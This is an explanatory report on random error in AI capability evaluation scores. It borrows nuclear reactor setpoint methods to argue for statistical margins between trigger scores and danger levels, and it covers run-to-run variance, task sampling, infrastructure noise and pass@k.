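# Random error in AI capability scores and the margin it requires below a danger level

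## Reactor trip setpoints and AI capability triggers

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and some governments, tie certain safety measures to what a model can do. For example, a company may commit to restricting access to any model that can break into well-defended computer networks. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call this kind of cutoff a capability threshold and suggest that it may serve as a key trigger for extra safety measures before a company takes a high-stakes step such as a release. Applying the threshold requires testing the model, and test scores vary by chance. The same model can get different scores on the same test on two different days, and would get a different score on another set of equally suitable tasks.

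Suppose a company's rule calls for action at 60% success on hacking exercises, and a new model solves 54 of the 100 exercises in the test. Read literally, the rule requires no action. But with 100 exercises, chance typically moves a score like this by about 5 percentage points, and occasionally by 8 or more. The model's true success rate, meaning its average over every exercise of this type and over many attempts, could be 50% or it could be 62%. Nobody can tell which from a single score of 54%, and a rule that consists only of a 60% threshold makes no allowance for this uncertainty.

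Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. A reactor's instruments shut it down when pressure, temperature or some other variable goes too high, but their measurements contain errors. Engineers therefore set the shutdown point below the dangerous value, by a margin they calculate from the size of the errors.

### How engineers choose the point at which a reactor shuts down

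An automatic reactor shutdown is called a trip, and the reading at which an instrument is set to start one is the trip setpoint. Engineers start from the safety limits, which US federal regulations define as limits on important process variables that protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. Safety analysts then simulate accidents. They assume that protective action starts when some variable, such as coolant pressure, reaches a particular value, called the analytical limit, and they check that the plant stays within its safety limits. The analysts do not normally allow for the accuracy of the installed instruments at this stage, according to *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), a recommended practice from the International Society of Automation (ISA), which writes the industry's setpoint standard.

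Instrument engineers take over from there. A sensor has a manufacturing tolerance, its electronics drift between calibrations, heat changes its behaviour, and the gauge that technicians use to calibrate it is itself slightly off. The engineers estimate each of these errors and combine them into one figure, the total loop uncertainty. For a variable that rises towards danger, the setpoint is then a subtraction, which an anonymous commenter cited from the standard in NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) (the NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission):

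trip setpoint = analytical limit − total loop uncertainty

In a made-up example, if the analytical limit is 2,400 pounds per square inch and the uncertainty is 40, the trip setpoint must be 2,360 or lower.

Nuclear plants did not always leave this margin. The industry wrote the first version of its standard in the mid-1970s, after operators had filed large numbers of event reports about setpoints that had drifted past their permitted values. According to the preface of ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), some plants had chosen a setpoint exactly equal to the limit in their operating licence, which left no apparent margin. The preface to an earlier edition (ISA, 2000) also describes setpoints so near the end of the instrument's range that drift carried them off the scale and disabled the trip. An AI company that considers a score of 60% dangerous and waits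 for a score of 60% before acting also leaves no margin. Putting the trigger near the top of a test's scale risks disabling it, because a few faulty tasks may keep any model from reaching it.

NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft guide that the agency later dropped in favour of the industry standard, distinguishes the setpoint from the "trippoint". The setpoint is a fixed number that engineers choose. The trippoint is the actual pressure at which the instrument trips on a given occasion, and measurement error makes it random and impossible to know exactly. In AI testing, likewise, the number in the company's rule is fixed, but the true capability of the model that first triggers it depends partly on chance.

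### What the NRC guide and the ISA standard require

Federal regulation requires the setting to be chosen so that automatic action corrects an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. In Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), NRC staff endorse the 2018 ISA standard as one acceptable way to meet the regulations. Compliance with the guide is voluntary, and a plant may use another method if it can show that the method satisfies the regulations.

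The standard's numerical test for random errors is the 95/95 criterion. The allowance for each source of random, independent error must cover 95% of the errors from that source, and the engineers must have 95% confidence that it does.

The second 95 is needed because engineers don't know the true spread of an instrument's errors and must estimate it from a limited number of measurements. A small sample can easily make the spread look smaller than it is, so they multiply the sample's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a measurement from the average) by a factor that is larger for smaller samples. For errors that follow a bell curve and matter in one direction only, the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives a factor of 7.655 for three measurements, 5.145 for four, 4.202 for five and 3.707 for six. With unlimited data, the factor would fall to 1.645.

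These factors are large enough to matter for AI tests, which developers may repeat only a few times. Suppose a developer runs a test five times and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. A naive allowance for random error in a single run would be 1.645 × 2, or 3.3 points. The 95/95 allowance is 4.202 × 2, or 8.4 points. Most of the difference comes from having only five runs. The first few extra runs reduce the factor the most, and going from three runs to six more than halves it.

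When there are too few data for a usable estimate of the error, the standard requires engineers to set a bounding value, a figure large enough to contain the error, and to document their grounds for it. They then treat that value as if it met the 95/95 criterion. They may not leave the error at zero just because nobody measured it. This provision may be the most useful one for AI testing. A developer with a single grader has no data on how much graders disagree, but it can count every doubtful answer as a success, see how far the score rises, and record that figure and the reason for it.

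ISA defines bias as a component of uncertainty that always has the same sign. For example, in February 1995, three safety-related pressure transmitters on the second reactor at the Surry nuclear power station turned out to be outside their tolerance. Investigators traced the error in part to a pressure gauge with no correction for temperature, according to NRC's *Improper Equipment Settings due to the use of Nontemperature-Compensated Test Equipment*. At a given temperature, such a gauge is wrong in the same direction every time, so repeating the measurement does not reduce the error. Under the standard, engineers total the random errors first and then add the biases algebraically, at full size and with their signs. The guide is a little less strict about individual terms, and those that are not random, not independent or not bell-shaped "may be added" algebraically or by another statistically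 appropriate method.

The guide also covers later checks, in which technicians measure the setpoint at each calibration and compare it with where they left it. In its 2014 draft, the NRC proposed a tolerance band wide enough for 95% of the changes that a healthy instrument would show, so 5% of checks on a healthy instrument would give a false alarm. A large change in the safe direction also counts, because it too suggests that the instrument is faulty or that the engineers misjudged its errors. Overestimating those errors is prudent when engineers set the margin, but it also widens the tolerance band, which hides faults. An AI developer could do the equivalent by rerunning its test on the same old model every few months and investigating any score outside the expected band.

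### The same terms in AI testing

The reactor terms carry over fairly directly. The table uses the hacking test from above, with a trigger score of 52% for illustration.

| Reactor | AI testing | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The harm that the rule is meant to prevent | A damaging attack on a real network |
| Analytical limit | Danger level: the true level of capability at which a safeguard, pause or other action is required | A true success rate of 60% |
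| Trip setpoint | Trigger score: the measured score at which the company acts | A score of 52% |
| Distance between the two, at least the total loop uncertainty | Margin | 8 points |
| Instrument channel | Capability evaluation | The 100 exercises and their scorer |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Another commenter on the NRC guide noted that the safety limit and the analytical limit usually concern different variables, because instruments often cannot measure the safety-limit variable directly. In AI, too, what people fear differs from what they can test. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions, because estimates of risk are still highly unreliable.

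The NRC staff replied to the commenter that both limits are set by a safety analysis, which is outside the scope of the standard. Similarly, an AI company can use statistics to decide how far below 60% to act, but not to decide whether 60% was the right danger level, and a generous margin below a badly chosen danger level gives little protection. The comparison is imperfect in other ways too, mainly because a plant can check a pressure gauge against a reference gauge, while nobody has a reference instrument for hacking ability.

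The rest of the vocabulary comes from testing and statistics:

- A *capability evaluation* is a test of how well a model does some kind of work, such as the 100 hacking exercises.
- A *task* is one item in the evaluation, such as retrieving a hidden file from one practice server.
- A *run* is one pass of the model through all the tasks under a fixed setup, so five runs of the 100 exercises produce 500 attempts.
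- A *scorer* is the person or program that marks the attempts, such as a script that checks whether the model retrieved the right file.
- The *standard error* is the standard deviation that the score would have over imagined repetitions of the whole measurement. For 54 successes in 100 it is about 5 points, provided the exercises are a random draw from all those that the test stands for.
- A *two-sided confidence interval* is a range around the score, from a method that captures the true level in a stated share of cases. For the score of 54% the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 64%.
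- A *one-sided confidence interval* has a limit at one end only. For the same score, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true level is below about 62%.
- *Bias* is error that pushes the score in one direction and does not average out, such as a time limit so short that it lowers the model's score in every run.

For a trigger, the one-sided interval is usually the relevant one, because the company wants to know whether the true level could be as high as 60%, which it could be here. Published error bars need some care, because "plus or minus 5 points" may mean one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. The NRC staff raised a similar point about instrument makers, who often didn't say whether their data met the 95/95 criterion. The staff wanted plants to justify any use of such data as if they met it.

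### Late and false triggers

A trigger can go wrong in two ways. In a late trigger, a model at or above the danger level scores below the trigger score, so the company does not act. In a false trigger, a model below the danger level scores above the trigger score, and the company acts needlessly.

Without a margin, late triggers are common. If the danger level and the trigger score are both 60%, a model whose true level is exactly 60% has nearly an even chance of scoring lower and not triggering action. Lowering the trigger score to 52% cuts that chance to about one in twenty, and the model that scored 54% would now trigger action. The lower trigger score also causes more false triggers. A model with a true level of 50% would score above 52% roughly one time in three.

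The 95/95 criterion does not by itself settle how small the chance of a late trigger should be, as a dispute over the 2014 draft showed. The NRC staff reasoned that if 95% of errors fall within the allowance, and errors are equally likely in both directions, then only half of the remaining 5% carry the reactor past its analytical limit, so the chance is at most 2.5%. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, objected in its *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141* (2014) that a method the NRC had already approved allowed 5%, and that the size of an instrument's error and the distance from setpoint to limit are "two different concepts". In comments that the institute attached, the utility DTE put the practical difference at a factor of 1.645 instead of 2, which makes the one-sided margin about 18% smaller.

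The institute has a point that an engineer can know the errors perfectly and still choose to sit one, two or three standard deviations from the limit. The 2021 guide keeps the 95/95 criterion for the errors but contains neither the 2.5% nor the 5% figure. Anyone who writes an AI trigger should therefore state what chance of a late trigger they accept, since "95%" alone could mean either. Both figures cover only measurement error. The NRC staff noted in the draft that equipment failures and software errors add to the risk.

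The two mistakes also harm different people. A false trigger can leave the developer with a delay, extra safeguards or lost sales, and it keeps customers from using a model that was safe to release. A late trigger mostly harms people outside the company, such as the owners of networks that somebody attacks with the model's help. A developer that both runs the test and sets the margin therefore bears most of the harm from false triggers but only some of the harm from late ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates of risk. Companies have the same incentive to underestimate error, because a lower estimate makes the margin smaller.

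Plant owners also want to avoid needless shutdowns. If the full allowance caused too many, the NRC staff wanted plants to consider better instruments, more accurate test equipment or more frequent calibration. The staff strongly discouraged shrinking the margin below the total uncertainty. For an AI developer, the corresponding remedies are more runs, more tasks and better scorers. All three cost money, but they reduce false triggers without raising the chance of missing a dangerous model.

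NuScale Power, a reactor company whose comments the Nuclear Energy Institute also attached, made a reasonable case for an exception. It preferred best estimates to the 95/95 criterion in emergency procedures, because the criterion could lead operators to act too early. The same argument applies wherever the action is itself risky. A wide margin does little harm if it only means adding a monitoring system to an AI model a month too soon. But abruptly withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on could hurt people, so a company that plans such a step should weigh false triggers more heavily when it sets the margin.

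### Where the random error comes from

Random error in a capability score has three main sources. Run-to-run variance is the variation in the score when the same model repeats the same tasks under the same setup. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Task sampling error arises because a test includes only some of the tasks it is meant to represent, and those may happen to be easier or harder than the rest. Scorer disagreement is the variation in the score when different graders, or the same grader twice, mark the same work.

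Suppose, for example, that the model that scored 54% has a true level of 62%. The 100 exercises in the test happen to be slightly hard, so the model would average 58% on them over many runs. In this run, it happens to solve only 55. The scorer then rejects one correct solution because the model saved the file under an unexpected name, so the reported score is 54%. All three errors lowered the score, and a model above the danger level appeared to be below it.

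More often the errors partly cancel. If their typical sizes are 4 points for the tasks, 3 for the run and 1 for the scorer, and they are independent, the typical total is about 5 points rather than 8. The largest source dominates that total, so it matters which one a developer tries to reduce. Running this test fifty times and averaging the results would remove nearly all of the 3 points from the run, but the 4 points from the choice of tasks would remain, because every run uses the same 100 exercises.

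## How much a score changes from run to run

In the hacking example, chance typically moved a single run's score by 3 points. That figure was an assumption, but researchers have measured similar ones on real tests.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

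A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it is set to always choose the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes this to rounding and server traffic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding has removed the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and it splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The probabilities for one user's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model chooses.

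The company's researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with them, or 42 after some improvement. SGLang, a widely available program for serving models, has since gained a deterministic mode that builds on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

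A deterministic mode helps a developer find faults in a test, because a change in the score can't then come from random sampling. It does not justify setting the run-to-run error to zero. The repeatable score is still only one of the many scores the model could have got, and if it is 4 points too low, it will be 4 points too low every time. In addition, people who misuse the model will run it with ordinary random sampling.

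Small differences matter more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a command line and reading the results of each step before the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 in which a model had to add a function to Django, a program for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

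When two runs diverge, they usually do so early. For one model in the study, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the 5th token at the usual temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0.

### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how these differences affect a whole score. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, where automated tests check the agent's repair. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results) and at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

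The table gives the average score over ten runs, in percent, and the standard deviation of a single run's score, in points.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
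| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. At temperature 0, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points in three of the six cases and was never smaller than at the usual temperature. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the apparent increases may be due to chance. Even so, a developer can't rely on temperature 0 to make scores steadier.

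Testing at temperature 0 can also lower a model's score. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower with one scaffold and 15 points lower with the other. A developer that tested such a model at temperature 0 to reduce noise would get just as much noise, plus a large downward bias that creates a high risk of a late trigger. The choice of scaffold changed Devstral-2's score by nearly 29 points, a difference that repeated runs with only the weaker scaffold would not have revealed.

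These standard deviations are for 500 tasks. If the tasks are otherwise similar, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100. Many tests of dangerous capabilities have fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, so their scores will be noisier.

Bjarnason and colleagues worked out how many runs it takes to tell two models apart. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run and Δ is the true difference between the models, the number of runs of each model is

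n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where 1.96 sets the chance of a false finding at 5% and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each model and a 1-point difference takes 36. Comparing one model with a fixed trigger score takes about half as many, because only one of the two numbers varies. Like the 95/95 factors, the formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The scores passed a standard check for this in 11 of the 12 combinations, though with ten runs the check would miss all but large departures.

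All three models have openly available weights, and none is at the frontier. The researchers expect the variation to grow on longer tasks, because an early difference has more steps to spread through, but they did not test this. They also did not test scaffolds that shorten the agent's record of its work as it goes, though many commercial products use them.

Newer work has found even more variation. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images. They varied five settings, including model size, time limit and instructions, and ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on every task. On the three tasks they pooled, differences between repeat runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores, more than all five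 settings combined, even after they removed runs that made no genuine attempt. The noise also differed greatly between tasks, so an estimate of it from one test is a poor guide to the noise in another.

### Sixty-four attempts at each question

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, looked at single questions instead of whole scores. They gave most of their models 64 attempts at each question from two tests, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA's 165 questions span three levels of difficulty and require reasoning, web searches and other tools. FRAMES questions require facts from several documents, and the researchers used a random sample of 50.

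With that many attempts they could split the variance of the results in two. Between-task variance is there because some questions are harder than others. Within-task variance is there because the model sometimes solves a question and sometimes fails it. The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is the between-task share of the total:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

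The ICC is 1 if a model solves some questions every time and fails the others every time, and 0 if it has the same chance of solving each question. In the GAIA results below, both models could search the web. The last column, calculated from the published variances, shows how much the score from a single run would typically vary.

| GAIA level | Model | Average score | ICC | Standard deviation of a single-run score |
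|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 3.8 points |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 3.2 points |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 2.7 points |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 2.7 points |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 4.1 points |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 6.0 points |

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing the ICC with every score, and they describe GPT-4o's Level 3 result, with an ICC of 0.304, as essentially unreliable. But the ICC can be misleading for setting a margin. GPT-5's Level 3 score has twice the ICC but varies more from run to run, by 6.0 points against 4.1. GPT-4o fails nearly every Level 3 question nearly every time, so there is little variance either between or within tasks, and a ratio of two small numbers can be high or low. A margin is measured in points, so the developer needs the within-task variance itself.

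Estimating the ICC reliably also takes many attempts per question. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate was 0.428 with two attempts per question and 0.304 with 64. The estimate is higher with few attempts because luck makes the questions look more different than they are. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the estimate settled after 8 to 16 attempts on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

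A developer has to measure run-to-run variance again for each new model, even on a test that it has used for years, because a model that scores higher than an older one can be more or less consistent. On FRAMES, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o with web search (77% against 64%) but was less consistent, with an ICC of 0.496 against 0.735. On the first level of GAIA, GPT-5 scored higher and was also more consistent.

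### Memory limits, server load and time of day

An agent's score depends partly on the computer it works on. Engineers at Anthropic noticed this when their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official ones. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system shut down an agent's workspace as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the official system allowed brief excesses.

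Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same model attempted the same tasks under six resource settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amounts to no limit. The share of tasks with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended amounts, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strict one, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

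Fewer crashes explain only part of that gap. Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amounts hardly changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only 1.6 points but the success rate rose by almost 4, because the extra resources made the test easier. In one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of standard software packages. This worked with plenty of memory, but under tight limits the workspace ran out of memory before the model had started writing its solution. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

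Whether a brief surge in memory use ends a particular attempt depends partly on chance. But ending an attempt this way can only turn a success into a failure, and the same memory limit applies in every run, so the overall effect is to bias scores downward.

Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic on the servers slows the model's responses, although they did not measure the effect. A developer that spreads its runs over many days can treat this variation as random error, because busy and quiet periods partly cancel out. If it runs every repetition in one busy afternoon, the slowdown affects them all, so the scores will agree closely and may all be too low. Anthropic therefore suggests running shared tests at several times of day and on several days.

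Outside testers often reach a model through another company's servers, which creates a further problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models through different providers. Some providers refused requests above a certain rate, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. Counting these as failures lowered the scores substantially, and by much more for some providers than for others. Epoch AI makes sure that almost no such errors remain in the results it normally publishes.

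All of these faults make a model look weaker than it is, which is the dangerous direction of error for a trigger. Anthropic recommends a ceiling of about three times the specified resources for Terminal-Bench, so that different models face a test of the same difficulty. That ceiling suits a leaderboard, but a test for a dangerous capability should probably allow more, because an attacker can rent a bigger machine. If the developer can't remove a limit, it should estimate the effect and add it to the margin in full, as nuclear engineers do with a known bias.

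### How to measure run-to-run variance

A developer can measure the random part with the following procedure:

1. Fix the setup and write it down, including the model version, temperature, scaffold, time limit and memory limit.
2. Run the whole test at least five times, on different days and at different hours.
3. Check every failure for signs of an infrastructure error. Repeat the attempts where the infrastructure failed, and keep a count of them.
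4. For each task, take the share p of the T attempts that succeeded and compute p × (1 − p) × T / (T − 1). The average over all tasks is the within-task variance.
5. Divide the within-task variance by the number of tasks and take the square root. The result is the standard deviation of a single run's score. For the average of T runs, divide it by the square root of T.
6. Compare the result with the actual spread of the daily scores.

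Suppose a model attempts the 100 hacking exercises on five different days. It solves 39 of them every time, 15 three times, 15 twice and 31 never, so its average score is 54%. Each of the 30 exercises with mixed results has an estimated variance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4, or 0.3, and the other 70 have a variance of zero. The within-task variance is the average over all 100 exercises, which is 30 × 0.3 / 100, or 0.09. The standard deviation is therefore 3 points for a single run's score and about 1.3 points for the average of the five runs.

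The sixth step is to check the calculation's assumption that the exercises are independent, meaning that bad luck on one has nothing to do with bad luck on another. If the daily scores were 51, 58, 53, 55 and 53, their standard deviation would be 2.6 points, close enough to the expected 3. If they were 46, 60, 54, 50 and 60, it would be about 6 points, and something must have affected many exercises at once, such as a slow server on the first day. The developer should look for the cause and use the larger figure until it finds one.

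If the daily scores pass this check, the developer can estimate the run-to-run variance much more precisely from the 500 individual results than from five scores. The appropriate 95/95 factor is then closer to 1.645 than to the 4.202 for five measurements.

Five runs are often enough for a test of this size. Epoch AI reports that testers usually run benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions, 8 to 32 times, but those questions cost little to run compared with long agent tasks. After the first few runs of the hacking test, most of the remaining error comes from the choice of exercises, and more runs cannot reduce it. The usual standard error of 5 points for 54 successes in 100 already includes both this error and the variation between runs, so adding the 3 points would count some of the error twice.

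The published result should include the score of every run, the dates, the within-task variance and the number of infrastructure errors, so that an outside reader can redo the calculation. An average alone doesn't show whether the scores from five runs were close together or differed by 14 points.

### How many tries count

A single-try success rate may not be enough to assess a danger, because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k tries as *pass@k*, and the chance of success in all k tries as *pass^k*. With one try, both equal the success rate.

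If a model succeeds on an exercise 30% of the time and its tries are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. Its pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten tries, is therefore about 97%. Its pass^10, the chance that all ten tries succeed, is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

This arithmetic works for one exercise but not for the average of a whole test. If a model solves 30% of the exercises every time and the rest never, extra tries don't help, and pass@10 and pass^10 are both 30%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore advise computing either measure for each exercise and then averaging.

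Assuming that a model has the same chance of solving every task can give estimates that are far off for pass@5 (the share of tasks solved at least once in five tries) and pass^5 (the share solved all five times). On SWE-bench, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks per try, which under that assumption implies a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both task by task and got 52.9% and 15.5%. The largest gain they found from extra tries was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 with the same scaffold at temperature 0.

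The task-by-task calculation uses the N tries that the developer has already made on a task, c of which succeeded. It asks what share of all possible groups of k tries would contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k tries from the N − c failures) / (number of ways to choose k tries from all N)

To calculate pass^k, the developer divides the number of ways to choose k tries from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all the tries. For pass@k, suppose three of ten tries succeed. There are 252 ways to choose five tries, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The formula needs at least k tries per task, so it can't give pass@10 from five runs.

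If the model has never solved a task, the formula gives a pass@k of zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the estimated standard error is also zero, although the true chance of success may not be. A task with a true success rate of 26% would produce ten straight failures about one time in twenty, and another ten tries would include a success 95% of the time.

Whether a rule requires action can depend on the number of tries the model gets at each exercise. The model in the worked example scored 54% per try, below a danger level of 60%. With ten tries, it would almost certainly solve the 30 exercises it sometimes solves, which would raise its score to about 69%, or higher if it can solve some of the 31 unsolved exercises. If only exercises solved on all ten tries counted, its score would fall to about 39%.

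The relevant figure depends on the consequences of a failed try for the attacker. Someone who looks for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, so pass@k with a large k is the better measure. An intruder in a monitored network may have only one try before the defenders respond, so the single-try rate better reflects the danger. The pass^k figure matters where a system has to work every time, for example when an agent must repeat a step many times without being caught. A danger level of "60% of the exercises" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how many tries the model gets at each exercise and whether one success is enough.

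## How much a score depends on which tasks are in the test

Repeated runs cannot remove the 4 points of task sampling error in the hacking example. Some evaluators would count this error as zero, because they care only about the score on those 100 exercises.

### A fixed exam or a sample of tasks

If the test is a fixed exam, the developer wants to measure how well the model does on these exact tasks, and the only uncertainty comes from run-to-run variance. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies intervals for a fixed set of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, instead treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a "super-population", an imagined, unlimited set of similar questions. The true score is then the average over that larger set, so the choice of questions adds error. For five runs of the hacking test, the standard error is 1.3 points if the test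 is a fixed exam and 4.2 points if it is a sample.

The fixed-exam view is fine for some purposes, such as checking whether a new model does better than the old one on the same exercises. Comparing the two task by task even cancels some of the error. But a danger level concerns whether a model could break into networks that are not in the test. The developer therefore has to generalise from the 100 practice servers to other targets, and an unlucky choice of exercises can mislead the developer.

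A confidence interval that treats a test as a fixed set of problems can greatly understate the uncertainty about a model's average score over the wider population of problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, simulated test results with the same statistical properties as those of three real models. 95% intervals of this kind contained the wider average in only 12%, 35% and 48% of cases.

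Developers choose test tasks that they can build, automate and mark, rather than drawing them at random as the sampling view assumes. Zhou and colleagues, who took the most recent problems from a programming website, acknowledge that random sampling is an idealisation in their own study. The standard error is therefore incomplete, but that is no reason to set it to zero. If practice servers are systematically easier to attack than real ones, the difference is a bias and needs a separate allowance.

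A company could also remove task sampling error from its trigger by specifying the exact test in its rule, for example "we act if the model solves 60% of these 100 exercises". But whoever chose 60% had to judge what that score implies about real networks, and that judgement is subject to the same uncertainty, which nobody has calculated.

### Splitting the error between tasks and runs

Suppose a test has n tasks and the model attempts each one R times. The observed success rate on a randomly chosen task varies because some tasks are harder than others (the between-task variance) and because attempts at the same task can turn out differently (the within-task variance). Averaging R attempts divides the within-task variance by R.

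The test score is an average over n such success rates. If the tasks are independent draws, this second averaging divides the sum of both parts by n:

variance of the score = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × R)

The standard error is the square root of this. More tasks reduce both terms, while more runs reduce only the one on the right.

In the earlier five-day example, the variance of the 100 observed success rates is 0.178. Part of that variance comes from luck in the runs, so the developer subtracts the within-task variance divided by the number of runs, which is 0.09/5, or 0.018. This leaves a between-task variance of 0.16. The table shows the standard errors for different ways of dividing up the attempts.

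| Exercises | Runs of each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 4.0 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

Two hundred exercises attempted once each give a more precise score than 100 exercises attempted 50 times each, for a twenty-fifth of the attempts.

### How much repeated runs can help

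Zhou and colleagues measured both variances on real models. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, whose automatic judge accepts or rejects each solution. Each model attempted every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for 15,840 attempts in total. They left two models out of the summary figures because those models' settings were inconsistent.

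Even unlimited repetitions would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most, because the models' results varied little between attempts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The ranking was also uncertain, with 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard too close to separate at the 95% level.

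An evaluator who runs 99 problems five times has 495 results, but they are not 495 independent observations. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling the results as if they were independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 59.6%, with a pooled 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for new problems of the same kind and 4.1 points for these 99. In the simulations, the pooled interval contained the average over the wider population only 60% to 72% of the time.

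A developer that pools its runs would therefore set a margin about half the proper size, although having 495 results would make the estimate look careful. The correct method is to average each task's runs first, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

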